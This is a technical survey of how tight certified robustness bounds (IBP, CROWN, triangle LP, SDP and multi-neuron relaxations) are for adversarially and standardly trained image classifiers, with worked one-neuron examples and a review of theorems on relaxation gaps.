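# How tight certified robustness bounds are for adversarially and standardly trained neural networks

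## Certified bounds, training methods and what "tight" means

Certified robustness is a mathematical guarantee that a neural network correctly classifies an input and every perturbed version of it up to a stated size. Interest in such guarantees began with adversarial examples, images that a classifier gets wrong even though a person can hardly tell them from the originals. An attack is a search for such an image. Finding one proves that the network is fragile, but a failed attack doesn't prove that it is robust, because a stronger attack might succeed. A certificate rules out the success of any attack limited to perturbations of the stated size.

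Finding the exact worst case usually takes too much computation, so a verifier computes a provable lower bound on it instead. The bound is tight if it is close to the true value and loose if it is far below, and a loose bound may leave a robust network without a certificate. The gap depends on the radius, the network's training and architecture, and the method that computes the bound. Training a network against attacks could plausibly also make it easier to bound, but testing this takes some care because researchers measure tightness in several ways that do not always agree. Nearly all the evidence comes from fairly small image classifiers on MNIST (greyscale handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes).

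### The verification problem

The networks in question alternate two kinds of layer. An affine layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix and adds a bias vector. A ReLU layer then applies max(0, z) to each entry z separately, so that each neuron is either off (output zero) or on (output equal to input). The final layer gives one number per class, the logit, and the network's answer is the class with the largest logit. For an image x₀ with true class y, the margin against a wrong class j is

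m_j(x) = f_y(x) − f_j(x),

where f_y and f_j are the two logits. Verification asks for the smallest margin over a ball around the image:

minimise m_j(x) subject to ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε.

The constraint limits the change in each pixel to ε in the ℓ∞ norm, and the Euclidean length of the whole change to ε in the ℓ2 norm. The network is robust on x₀ if the smallest margin is positive for every wrong class. A certified bound is a proven lower bound on that smallest margin, so a positive bound for every wrong class is a certificate of robustness. Here ε is the verification radius. It can differ from the training radius, which is the size of the perturbations used during training.

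Deciding whether the smallest margin is positive is NP-hard. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argued this in *Reluplex* by translating 3-SAT into a network. 3-SAT is the problem of finding true and false values that satisfy a list of clauses, each of which joins three variables or their negations by "or". If q₁, q₂ and q₃ are a clause's three entries, coded as 1 for true and 0 for false, then one ReLU is enough to compute 1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃), which equals 1 when at least one entry is true and 0 otherwise. These outputs sum to n over n clauses exactly when the input satisfies all of them. A general method for finding extreme outputs of ReLU networks would therefore solve 3-SAT.

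The original proof had errors, such as treating real-valued inputs as truth values. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, repaired it and showed that the problem stays NP-hard with a single hidden layer and a single output. Their proof also shows that the difficulty comes from the number of on/off patterns of the ReLUs, which can double with each ReLU whose state is undetermined. For a fixed pattern, the network is linear and the question becomes a linear program, solvable in polynomial time. If the number of ReLUs is bounded, the whole problem is polynomial, because one can try every pattern.

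### Attacks and training

The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from the image or a random point near it and repeatedly steps in a direction that lowers the margin (or raises the loss), moving any point that has left the ball back into it after each step. Every resulting image is an allowed perturbation, so its margin is an upper bound on the smallest margin. The true minimum therefore lies between the certified bound and the PGD result.

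PGD can fail to find the true minimum even on small networks. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) shows a handwritten eight that the network still classified as an eight after 200 PGD iterations with ten random restarts at ε = 0.1. Exhaustive search found a perturbation of the same size that made the network classify it as a two.

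Standard training minimises the cross-entropy loss, a measure of how little probability the network gives the true class, on unperturbed examples. Adversarial training minimises the same loss on examples that an attack, usually PGD, has perturbed. It lowers the loss at the points the attack finds and leaves the rest of the ball without any guarantee. Certified training instead minimises a bound on the worst-case loss. In the version of Gowal and colleagues, the verifier first computes an interval for each logit, then builds a pessimistic set of logits from the lower end for the true class and the upper end for every other class. The training loss is

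κ · (loss on the ordinary logits) + (1 − κ) · (loss on the pessimistic logits).

Training starts with κ = 1 and a radius of zero, which is standard training, then gradually lowers κ (to ½ in most of the experiments) while raising the radius to its target. The objective includes the bound, so this training favors weights that give a good bound. Adversarial training has no such term, so any effect it has on tightness is indirect.

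### Methods for computing bounds

Interval bound propagation (IBP) is the method that needs the least computation, about as much as two forward passes. It propagates an interval for each neuron through the network, with centre μ and half-width r. An affine layer maps these to Wμ + b and |W|r, where |W| holds the absolute values of the weights, and a ReLU acts on each endpoint. IBP ignores all dependence between neurons. If two neurons compute the same value v, their difference is always zero, but IBP bounds it as though each neuron could vary independently within its interval, so the bounds can be far from zero.

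Linear bound propagation keeps part of that dependence. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) introduced CROWN in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*. CROWN encloses each neuron's activation between two straight lines. It works backward from the output, layer by layer, replacing each activation with its upper or lower line depending on the sign of the weight that multiplies it, until a linear function Ω·x + d of the input remains. The minimum of this function over an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε around x₀ has a closed form, Ω·x₀ − ε‖Ω‖₁ + d. On a network with more than 10,000 neurons, the computation took about a minute on one processor core.

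The lines depend on the interval [l, u] that encloses the neuron's input. If the interval does not contain zero in its interior, the ReLU is stable, meaning it is off or on throughout, and a single linear function describes it exactly. If l < 0 < u, the ReLU is unstable. The upper line is the chord from (l, 0) to (u, u), and the lower line passes through the origin with some slope α between 0 and 1. CROWN picks α = 1 if u exceeds −l and α = 0 otherwise. A later variant, α-CROWN, optimises the slopes. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) still uses α-CROWN as a baseline.

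The triangle relaxation keeps both extreme lower lines at once. It allows any output v with

max(0, z) ≤ v ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

a triangle that contains the bent graph of the ReLU and is the smallest convex set to do so. Minimising the margin under these constraints is a linear program (LP). Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, proved that its optimum is a limit for the whole family of methods that relax ReLUs one at a time. Semidefinite (SDP) relaxations fall outside that family, since they also constrain products of neuron values. They give some of the tightest known bounds for ℓ2 perturbations, but Chiu and colleagues put their practical limit at roughly ten thousand neurons.

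All the linear methods need the intervals [l, u], called intermediate bounds, before they can draw any lines. A verifier gets them by treating each hidden neuron as if it were the output and bounding it with the layers below. A wide interval in an early layer weakens the relaxation there, which makes the intervals in later layers wider still. Computing every intermediate bound by LP is also slow. Salman and colleagues estimate that ten images and a network of 10,000 neurons would require around 100,000 linear programs, or eleven days at ten seconds each. *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2021) notes that verifiers usually compute the intermediate bounds with a fast propagation method and use most of their computation on the output.

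A complete verifier would settle every case given unlimited time. Such verifiers usually use branch and bound. The verifier computes a lower bound on the margin by relaxation and an upper bound from any perturbed image it has found. If the lower bound is negative and the upper bound is positive, it picks an unstable ReLU and splits the problem in two, with the neuron on in one subproblem and off in the other. The neuron is linear in each subproblem, so the relaxation tightens. A subproblem needs no more work once its lower bound is positive. *Reluplex* fits the same scheme, as *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) points out. Its time to prove robustness for one input to an aircraft collision-avoidance network with 300 ReLUs rose with the radius, from 6 seconds at ε = 0.01 to 221 seconds at 0.025 and more than four hours at 0.1. *Cascading Robustness Verification*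 (2026) still describes a trade-off between complete methods, which can take time exponential in the network's size, and convex relaxations, which are fast but loose.

### One neuron worked through

Take a neuron in the first layer with weights w and bias b. At the unperturbed image its input is c = w·x₀ + b. Over an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε the input ranges over [c − h, c + h], with half-width

h = ε‖w‖₁,

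where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. (For an ℓ2 ball the half-width is ε‖w‖₂.) The neuron is unstable exactly when |c| < h. The chord of the triangle then lies above the ReLU everywhere except at the two ends, and the vertical distance is greatest at z = 0, where the ReLU gives 0 and the chord gives −ul/(u − l). Substituting l = c − h and u = c + h, the greatest error is

(h² − c²)/(2h).

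For c = 0.2, the error is 0 at h = 0.1 (where the neuron is stable), 0.083 at h = 0.3 and 0.267 at h = 0.6. The error is zero up to h = |c|, then at first grows at the same rate as h. For large h it approaches h/2.

Whether this error reaches the final bound depends on the rest of the network. The triangle never understates a ReLU's output, so it does harm only where the neuron enters the margin with a negative sign. Even then a single neuron is harmless on its own. A linear function of one neuron's input and output has its minimum at a corner of the triangle, and all three corners lie on the true graph. Harm arises when other neurons fed by the same input hold the minimum in the middle of the interval. A network with one input shows it:

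margin = 0.2 + ReLU(2x) − ReLU(x), with x₀ = 0.2.

The margin is 0.2 for negative x and 0.2 + x for positive x, so the network is robust at every radius. The neuron with the negative sign is the one computed above, with c = 0.2 and h = ε. The relaxation encloses the two ReLUs separately, so it allows ReLU(x) to take its greatest excess at x = 0 while ReLU(2x) stays at zero.

| Radius ε | Interval for x | Greatest triangle error | True smallest margin | Best triangle bound |
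|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | [0.1, 0.3] | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.3 | [−0.1, 0.5] | 0.083 | 0.2 | 0.117 |
| 0.6 | [−0.4, 0.8] | 0.267 | 0.2 | −0.067 |

At ε = 0.1 the relaxation is exact. At 0.3 it is loose but still certifies the network. Beyond roughly 0.48 it no longer does, although the true margin has stopped falling. In this example, the gap between the bound and the true margin equals the relaxation's largest error on the one neuron. In a large network, many unstable neurons add to the gap, and the weights that follow each neuron scale its error.

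The half-width depends on the radius and the first-layer weights only through their product. With c held fixed, halving either one therefore has the same effect on the triangle, taking h from 0.6 to 0.3 and the error from 0.267 to 0.083. Keeping c fixed while the weights shrink generally requires changing the bias. If c halves along with h, the neuron is just as unstable as before, the error shrinks only in proportion to h, and doubling the next layer's weights cancels even that reduction. In deeper layers the equivalence between radius and weights is no longer exact, because the half-width there also depends on earlier layers and on how loose their intermediate bounds are. But the first-layer case already complicates any comparison between training methods. Two networks verified at the same ε can have very different half-widths relative to their centres, and a training method that shrinks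 the ratio h/|c| makes verification easier for much the same reason that a smaller radius does.

### Three gaps between a bound and an attack

Researchers rarely know the true smallest margin, so they report a certified lower bound on it and the smallest margin PGD found. The distance between these two values has three parts. The optimisation gap is the distance from the bound the solver has reached to the best bound its relaxation can give. The relaxation gap is the distance from that best bound to the true smallest margin. The attack's shortfall is the distance from the true smallest margin to the one PGD found.

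The one-input network at ε = 0.6 has all three. Suppose the verifier uses a single lower line of slope α for ReLU(2x), as CROWN does. The bound is then the minimum of −0.067 + (2α − ⅔)x over the interval from −0.4 to 0.8. CROWN's rule picks α = 1 and gives −0.6, which is no better than IBP here. A solver that improves the slope reaches −0.2 at α = ½ and the triangle's optimum of −0.067 at α = ⅓. Suppose the solver stops at −0.2, and a PGD attack takes one step of size 0.15 from x₀ and stops at x = 0.05, where the margin is 0.25. The bound and the attack's margin are then 0.45 logits apart, of which 0.133 is optimisation gap, 0.267 is relaxation gap and 0.05 is the attack's shortfall. A longer solver run removes the optimisation gap and another PGD step removes the attack's shortfall, but only a different relaxation or branching reduces the relaxation gap.

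The split assumes that the intermediate bounds are fixed. Tightening them changes the triangles, so any resulting improvement counts as a reduction in the relaxation gap, even when it comes from more computing time.

On real networks, a complete verifier can bound how much of the gap between attack and certificate comes from each source. Salman and colleagues tested an adversarially trained MNIST network with one hidden layer of 500 neurons at ε = 0.1. PGD found adversarial examples, or plain errors, for 11.51% of test images. The triangle LP, which they solved exactly and so without an optimisation gap, left 60.14% uncertified. A complete verifier based on mixed-integer programming, given an hour per problem, found adversarial examples for 14.36% and certified all but 30.81%, so the true error lies between those two figures. Of the 48.6 percentage points between attack and certificate, at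 least 2.9 therefore come from adversarial examples that PGD missed and at least 29.3 from the looseness of the relaxation. The remaining 16 or so could come from either.

Chiu and colleagues divide the looseness of bound propagation differently, into geometric loss and functional loss. Geometric loss comes from enclosing the set of reachable neuron inputs in a larger, simpler shape, and functional loss comes from restricting the linear bounds drawn over that shape. They say α-CROWN has only geometric loss within a layer, but this can be severe for ℓ2 perturbations because the corners of the box around an n-dimensional ball are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface.

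### Measures of tightness

The most direct measure is the distance in logits between the certified bound and the PGD margin. Chiu and colleagues plot both against the radius, averaged over 20 images and all nine wrong classes. But the scale of logits is arbitrary. Multiplying the final layer's weights and biases by ten makes the distance ten times larger without changing any classification or certificate. Logit sizes may differ between networks trained with different methods, so a difference in their raw distances may reflect only this scale.

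Comparing verified accuracy with PGD accuracy avoids the problem of scale, because it uses only the signs of the margins. But a looser bound can certify an image when a tighter bound on another network does not. A bound of 1 on a true smallest margin of 5 is off by 4 logits and certifies the image, while a bound of −0.1 on a true smallest margin of 0.5 is off by only 0.6 and does not. The gap between the two accuracies also shrinks when PGD accuracy is low, because little accuracy is left to verify. In the experiments of Salman and colleagues, PGD error and LP-certified error differ by under two points for a network from certified training at ε = 0.4, but PGD defeats that network on 82% of images.

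A third measure compares radii. For each image, a search over ε finds the smallest radius at which PGD succeeds and the largest at which the verifier still gives a certificate. The result may appear as a ratio or, in the form Salman and colleagues use, as a percentage gap,

(attacked radius − certified radius) / attacked radius × 100,

so that a ratio of 2 corresponds to a gap of 50%. Rescaling the logits has no effect on it. But each network gets its test near its own certified radius, which may be several times larger for one network than for another, so the measure does not describe how loose the bounds are at any common radius.

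Distance to the relaxation's optimum measures only the optimisation gap, so it is the right measure for judging a solver. In the one-input network at ε = 0.6, however, a fully converged solver has a distance of zero and still fails to certify a robust network, which makes the distance a poor measure for judging a certificate.

*On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2021) uses another measure, the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius. On one standardly trained MNIST network, IBP scores 0.73 and CROWN 3.36. This measure ranks methods on a fixed network, but comparing it across networks would mix tightness with robustness, since a more robust network can have a larger area even under a looser method.

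These choices can reverse a comparison. Salman and colleagues measured attacked and certified radii for a convolutional CIFAR-10 network (CNN-WIDE-4) after standard and adversarial training, using the triangle LP as the verifier. The differences and ratios below are calculated from their mean radii.

| | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Mean attacked radius | 0.0110 | 0.0716 |
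| Mean certified radius | 0.0046 | 0.0355 |
| Difference of the means | 0.0063 | 0.0361 |
| Ratio of the means | 2.37 | 2.02 |
| Median percentage gap | 33% | 43% |

The standardly trained network has tighter bounds by a factor of nearly six when measured by the difference of the means, mostly because all its radii are small. The adversarially trained network has tighter bounds when measured by the ratio of the means. The median percentage gap is again smaller for the standardly trained network, because the median counts every image equally, whereas a few images with large radii can dominate a ratio of means. The sample was ten images, too few to say which network has tighter bounds in general.

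## What theorems say about looseness

Theorems can settle some questions about looseness that a small sample of images cannot. They show where a gap can arise and which methods cannot remove it. Most take the weights as given and assume nothing about how they were trained. The only theorem below about training covers IBP training, not adversarial training.

### The convex relaxation barrier

A verifier that relaxes ReLUs one at a time can solve the LP directly or work on a dual problem. A dual problem moves constraints into the objective, each scaled by an adjustable multiplier. Every choice of multipliers gives a valid lower bound on the margin, and the solver searches for the highest one. The verifier can take the dual of the LP, which replaces each ReLU with a triangle, or of the original problem, which keeps the true ReLUs. The second looks more promising because it contains no triangles.

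Salman and colleagues proved that it has no such advantage. The LP, its dual and the dual of the original problem all have the same optimum, provided they use the same intermediate bounds. In the dual of the original problem, the equations that connect the layers move into the objective, which leaves a small separate problem for each hidden neuron:

minimise μz − λ · max(0, z) over l ≤ z ≤ u,

where μ and λ are multipliers. The objective is a linear function of the point (z, max(0, z)) on the ReLU's graph. A linear function has the same minimum over a set as over the set's convex hull, and the convex hull of this graph is the triangle. Replacing the true ReLU with the triangle therefore changes nothing, whatever the multipliers, and the two duals have the same optimum. For ReLU networks, ordinary LP duality then gives the LP the same optimum as its dual. Salman and colleagues extend the result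 to other activations, such as the sigmoid, for which the relaxed problem is convex but no longer an LP.

The theorem covers networks of any depth with any weights, so it applies to untrained, standardly trained and adversarially trained networks. It does not give the size of the relaxation gap, which is zero for a network with no unstable ReLUs within the radius. Salman and colleagues point out that certified training may still produce networks with accurate LP bounds. Adversarial training could in principle do the same without contradicting the theorem.

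"A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks" attributes the looseness to the errors of the triangle relaxations, the build-up of errors in the intermediate bounds, and the box over which the verifier relaxes each layer. The box has a separate interval for each neuron, so it includes combinations of values that the neurons never take together. A method can get past the barrier by improving on any of these three, as branching and SDP relaxations do.

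The barrier also applies only to relaxations that treat the ReLU as a function of one number, its input z. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) still relaxes one neuron at a time but treats its output as a function of all the values that feed into z. Take the neuron ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with both inputs between 0 and 1, so that z ranges over [−1, 1]. At the corner x₁ = x₂ = 1, z is 0 and the triangle allows an output of up to ½. The convex hull of the neuron's graph over the square allows only the true output there, 0, because a corner of a square is not an average of other points in the square. Over the whole square, the hull's upper limit is the smaller of x₁ and 1 − x₂, whereas the triangle's is (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2.

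With n inputs whose weights alternate in sign (n even), the same calculation gives an excess of n/4 at the corner where every input is 1. This agrees with a proposition by Tjandraatmadja and colleagues that the difference between the two relaxations can grow linearly with the number of inputs. The tighter relaxation may need exponentially many inequalities, but a solver doesn't have to list them all because it can find a violated one in time linear in n. These results also hold for arbitrary weights and don't take training into account.

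### Interval bounds, width and depth

IBP is much looser than the triangle, but its looseness is simple enough to calculate. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, define the tightness of IBP on an output as

τ = (width of the smallest interval that contains the true outputs) / (width of the interval IBP computes).

A τ of 1 means IBP is exact, and a τ near 0 means its interval is far too wide. Multiplying all of a layer's weights by a constant leaves τ unchanged, so τ avoids the scaling problem that affects distances in logits.

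The theory covers deep linear networks, which have several weight matrices but no ReLUs. With two layers, the output is W₂W₁x. If each input coordinate can change by up to ε, the true half-widths of the output ranges are ε times the row sums of |W₂W₁|, while interval bound propagation (IBP) gives ε times the row sums of |W₂||W₁|. IBP takes absolute values before multiplying, so positive and negative contributions cannot cancel.

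IBP can be tight for one network and loose for another that computes the same function. Suppose a network's two hidden neurons compute x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, and its output is their sum, 2x₁. The output's true half-width is 2ε, but IBP gives each hidden neuron a half-width of 2ε and the output 4ε, so τ = ½. If both hidden neurons compute x₁ instead, the output is still 2x₁, but IBP gives it a half-width of 2ε, so τ = 1.

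Mao and colleagues proved that IBP is exact on every box for a two-layer linear network if and only if, for each pair of an input and an output, all nonzero products of weights along the paths between them have the same sign, so that none cancel. If W₂W₁ is a d × d matrix and none of the weights or products are zero, this condition leaves only 2d − 1 of the matrix's d² signs free, or 19 out of 100 for d = 10.

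Random weights are far from meeting this condition. For two layers with independent Gaussian weights of mean zero and d hidden neurons, the ratio of the expected widths is

τ(d) = √π · Γ((d + 1)/2) / (d · Γ(d/2)),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. For large d this is close to √(π/(2d)). The true width comes from a sum of d terms with random signs, which mostly cancel and leave something of order √d. IBP adds up the d absolute values, so its width is of order d. The tightness is about 0.79 for two hidden neurons, 0.39 for ten, 0.13 for a hundred and 0.056 for five hundred.

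The loss of tightness compounds with depth. For L layers whose narrowest hidden layer has d neurons, the expected tightness at initialisation is at most τ(d)^⌊L/2⌋. With six layers and at least 500 neurons in each hidden layer, that is below 0.0002. This limit doesn't depend on the variance of the weights, so initialising with smaller weights doesn't raise it.

Very narrow layers cause a different problem after training. Suppose the data have d dimensions but lie in a random k-dimensional subspace, with k much smaller than d. A linear layer of width k can then compress each point, and a second layer can restore it perfectly. Mao and colleagues showed that IBP nevertheless enlarges the box around a point by a factor of about 0.64k on average. Even the smallest possible box grows in proportion to √k. For k = 10, the factors are roughly 6.4 and 2.5.

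ReLU networks need a local definition of tightness, which compares how fast the two intervals grow as ε rises from zero. For a two-layer ReLU network at initialisation with inputs distributed symmetrically around zero, local tightness is about √2 times the tightness of the linear network, because half the neurons are off and so fewer terms cancel each other.

These rates apply to IBP, not to the linear relaxations. In the limit of small ε, every ReLU is stable unless its input is exactly zero, so the triangle relaxation is exact. In a deep linear network, it is exact at every radius. The rates therefore measure the looseness that IBP adds in the affine layers, where CROWN and the LP add none. Width and depth may well loosen linear relaxations too, through unstable ReLUs and intermediate bounds, but this theory doesn't give a rate for that.

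The one theorem about training comes from the same analysis. It assumes a deep linear network in which the true and IBP widths differ by the same factor τ for every pair of an input and an output. It also limits how strongly the entries of the true matrix |W₂W₁| respond to changes in the weights, compared with those of |W₂||W₁|. Let R(ε) be the expected loss computed from IBP bounds at radius ε, so that R(0) is the standard loss. Under these assumptions,

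⟨∇(R(ε) − R(0)), ∇τ⟩ ≤ 0 for every ε > 0,

where both gradients are with respect to the weights. Gradient descent moves against the gradient of the loss, so to first order the extra part of the IBP loss pushes τ up or leaves it unchanged. The result describes the direction of a small step and does not say how tight the network will be at the end of training. Mao and colleagues prove nothing similar for PGD training, which barely changes τ in their experiments.

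### When semidefinite relaxations are exact

SDP relaxations rewrite the ReLU equation v = max(0, z) as the equivalent conditions v ≥ 0, v ≥ z and v(v − z) = 0. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, built a relaxation from this kind of reformulation because earlier relaxations were loose on networks that had not been trained against them. The relaxation replaces every number in the network with a vector and every product of two numbers with an inner product. A fixed unit vector e represents the number 1, and each vector's component along e gives the value of the number it replaces. The bound is exact if all the vectors in the best solution are parallel to e, because the solution then corresponds to a real input. Otherwise, the relaxation may reach a margin that no real input has.

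The one-input network from the previous section, with margin 0.2 + ReLU(2x) − ReLU(x) and x₀ = 0.2, shows how this happens at ε = 0.6. The relaxation requires the vector for x to lie within 0.6 of the vector 0.2e, and a vector perpendicular to e with length √0.32 ≈ 0.566 satisfies this. The condition v(v − z) = 0 places the vector for ReLU(x) on a sphere whose diameter runs from the origin to the vector for x, so its component along e can be as large as 0.283. The vector for ReLU(2x) can be zero because the vector for x has no component along e. The SDP optimum is therefore 0.2 − 0.283 = −0.083, which is looser than the triangle bound of −0.067. The true minimum is 0.2.

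In this case the basic SDP relaxation is slightly looser than the LP. Salman and colleagues note that neither relaxation is always tighter, and that the LP can be tighter when a layer has only one neuron. Adding the triangle's upper line to the SDP would raise its bound to at least −0.067. At ε = 0.1, where both ReLUs are stable, the SDP gives the exact value, 0.3.

*On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples* (2020) studies when the vectors stay parallel. Its theorems concern a least-squares version of the attack problem, where the attacker seeks an output close to a chosen target instead of a negative margin. The paper gives a necessary and sufficient condition for exactness for a single neuron, and sufficient conditions for one hidden layer. The example above shows that exactness in the least-squares problem does not guarantee exactness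 for margins.

With several hidden layers, the relaxation is usually loose except in a trivial case. The geometry suggests that this is because the middle layers have no fixed vectors next to them, so their vectors can more easily turn away from e. In a network with one hidden layer, the hidden vectors lie between an input close to a fixed image and an output close to a fixed target, and the vectors for both the image and the target are parallel to e.

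Chiu and Zhang (2023), in *Tight Certification of Adversarially Trained Neural Networks via Nonconvex Low-Rank Semidefinite Relaxations*, restrict the vectors to r dimensions, which gives a series of problems between the original problem and the SDP. When r = 1, every vector is parallel to e and the problem is the original one. Increasing r can lower the optimum but never raise it, and at r = n + 1, where n is the number of neurons including the inputs, the problem is the full SDP. Their theorems give conditions under which a solver can recognise a global optimum of these harder, nonconvex problems. They do not relate the size of the gap to how the network was trained.

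*Order-2 Tightness of Block-Sparse SOS Relaxations for One-Layer ReLU Network Verification* (Azuma, Kim and Yamashita, 2026) gives a more recent exactness result for a stronger relaxation, based on sums of squares, of networks with one hidden layer. To prove that the margin is at least m, a verifier writes the margin minus m as a sum of squared polynomials plus suitable multiples of the constraints. A semidefinite program can search for such a formula if its degree is limited, and at "order 2" the limit is four. To keep the search small, the paper splits the unstable ReLUs into groups that share no inputs and looks for a separate formula for each group.

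Their theorem proves that the bound is exact over a box of inputs if the unstable ReLUs meet several conditions:

- Each unstable ReLU shares inputs with at most one other.
- In each pair that shares inputs, the shared inputs affect both neurons through the same weighted sum.
- Each neuron in such a pair also has private inputs, with enough influence to turn it on or off whatever the shared inputs are.
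- The margin depends on the inputs of a pair only through that shared sum, the two neurons' private sums and their outputs.

The shared sum is then the only link between the two neurons. Azuma and colleagues show that joining the convex hulls of the individual neurons at a common value of this sum gives the exact hull of the pair, so treating the neurons separately adds no looseness.

Few image classifiers come close to meeting these conditions. In a fully connected first layer, every neuron takes every pixel as input, so two unstable ReLUs have no private inputs. The theorem then covers the network only if at most one ReLU is unstable. The one-input network fails the conditions for the same reason. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so the relaxation could still be exact when they don't hold. They depend on the weights, biases and radius, so training affects them only through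 the weights and biases.

### Limits that hold for every network computing a function

The theorems discussed so far describe the bounds of a given network. Other work starts from a function and considers every ReLU network that computes it. If none of these networks has exact bounds, no training method can produce one that does.

*Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) calls the analysis of a network precise if the relaxation gives the true minimum and maximum of the output on every box of inputs. The paper studies continuous piecewise linear functions, the class that ReLU networks compute. The table shows whether every function in a class can be computed by some finite network whose analysis is precise. For CROWN, the paper fixes the slope of the lower bounding line at 0 or at 1 for all neurons.

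| Relaxation | Number of inputs | All piecewise linear | Monotone | Convex | Monotone and convex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | One | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| CROWN, fixed slope | One | Open in 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Triangle | One | Open in 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Multi-neuron | One | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Triangle | Two or more | No | No | No | No |

Tighter relaxations can give exact bounds for more functions of one input. No ReLU network encodes |x| in a way that IBP can bound exactly, but suitable networks exist for every convex function under CROWN and the triangle relaxation. The triangle relaxation is also exact for exponentially more networks encoding the same convex function than CROWN is. Baader and colleagues therefore conjecture that certified training with tighter relaxations could find better networks if the optimisation were not so much harder.

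With two inputs, the triangle fails even on max(x₁, x₂). A network can compute this function as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), which contains the neuron from the earlier example. Suppose the margin is 1.2 − max(x₁, x₂) and both inputs range from 0 to 1, so the true smallest margin is 0.2. At x₁ = x₂ = 1, the triangle allows the ReLU an output of ½ instead of 0, and the bound falls to −0.3. Baader and colleagues proved that every finite ReLU network for max(x₁, x₂) has some box on which its triangle bounds are not exact, although another network might do better on this square.

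The impossibility theorem only rules out bounds that are exact on every box, whereas a verifier needs only good bounds on the balls around particular images. Baader and colleagues also cite an earlier result that, for any continuous function on a bounded closed domain and any tolerance, some finite ReLU network approximates the function and has IBP bounds within that tolerance on every box. That network may be very large, and training may never find it, but its existence means that the theorem alone cannot explain large gaps in practice.

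A relaxation that uses more information can also avoid the failure. The relaxation by Tjandraatmadja and colleagues is exact for x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) on every box, because it uses the exact convex hull of the network's only neuron and the output is linear over that hull. Multi-neuron relaxations enclose the inputs and outputs of several ReLUs jointly. In the one-input network, ReLU(2x) is always twice ReLU(x). A relaxation that takes the joint convex hull of the two neurons over their true inputs preserves this equality, so the margin is 0.2 plus a non-negative number and the bound is exactly 0.2.

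*Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024) formalises this with a relaxation that takes the joint convex hull of up to k ReLUs in each layer and uses triangles for the others. If no layer has more than k neurons, this equals the most precise layer-by-layer relaxation. Even that relaxation passes a convex set from one layer to the next, although the set of values a ReLU layer can produce is often not convex. These results, too, depend on the function and the network's structure, not on how the network was trained.

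### The missing theorem about adversarial training

There appears to be no proof that PGD training tightens certified bounds for any of these relaxations. In 2023, Chiu and Zhang still described it as unknown whether SDP methods could tightly certify adversarially trained networks.

A proof would have to show that adversarial training gives the weights some property that makes the relaxation tight. Several properties would suffice. For example, the triangle relaxation is exact if no ReLU is unstable, and IBP is exact in a linear network if the contributions along different paths never cancel. But nobody has proved that PGD training moves a network towards any such property.

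A linear classifier suggests why adversarial training might tighten certified bounds. An ℓ∞ perturbation of size ε can lower its margin w · x + b by up to ε‖w‖₁, so adversarial training penalises large weights. Smaller weights could also mean narrower intervals and fewer unstable ReLUs. In a deep network, however, adversarial training penalises the sensitivity of the final margin, whereas looseness depends on the intervals of individual neurons. The final margin can be insensitive even when these intervals are wide, because large contributions can cancel.

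Networks with the same losses can have bounds of different tightness. The simplest example is the two linear networks that compute 2x₁, which have the same worst-case loss at every radius, although τ is ½ for one and 1 for the other. The same can happen with ReLU networks and the triangle relaxation. The margin 0.2 + ReLU(2x) − ReLU(x) equals 0.2 + ReLU(x) for every x, so networks that compute it in these two ways have identical standard and adversarial losses. At ε = 0.6, however, the triangle bound is −0.067 for the version with two ReLUs and exactly 0.2 for the version with one.

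A low adversarial loss alone therefore does not imply tight bounds. To connect the two, one would have to prove that gradient descent on this loss, starting from the usual random weights, tends to reach networks that are easier to bound. Mao and colleagues could avoid this difficulty because the gradient of the IBP loss depends directly on how the network computes its output. No one has yet proved whether training on the adversarial loss generally tightens or loosens the bounds.

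## Why bounds can stay loose after many solver iterations

The theorems above limit the best bound a relaxation can give, but a solver often stops before it reaches that bound. A loose result on a trained network may come from the optimisation gap, which more iterations would reduce, or from the relaxation gap, which they would leave unchanged. The two are easy to confuse because with either one, the bound can stop improving while still far below the PGD margin. Experiments have found both gaps on real networks.

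### How a dual solver computes a bound

Let v₀ be the input image. Hidden layer k has inputs z_k = W_k v_{k−1} + b_k and outputs v_k = max(0, z_k), and the margin is w·v_K + b, where K is the number of hidden layers. In 2018 Dvijotham and colleagues published a solver that moves both kinds of equation into the objective, a technique called Lagrangian relaxation. In this notation, its dual function is

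d(μ, λ) = min [ w·v_K + b + Σ μ_k·(z_k − W_k v_{k−1} − b_k) + Σ λ_k·(v_k − max(0, z_k)) ].

The minimum is over all v₀ in the ball and all z_k and v_k within their intermediate bounds. The equations connecting these values are no longer constraints. Their violations are added to the objective, weighted by the multipliers μ_k and λ_k.

Every choice of multipliers gives a valid bound. For a real image, both brackets are zero and the expression equals the margin. The minimisation covers every image in the ball and many combinations of values that no image produces, so its result cannot exceed the smallest margin. A dual solver can therefore stop after any iteration and still return a certified bound, whereas many standard LP methods give a valid bound only once they have fully solved the problem.

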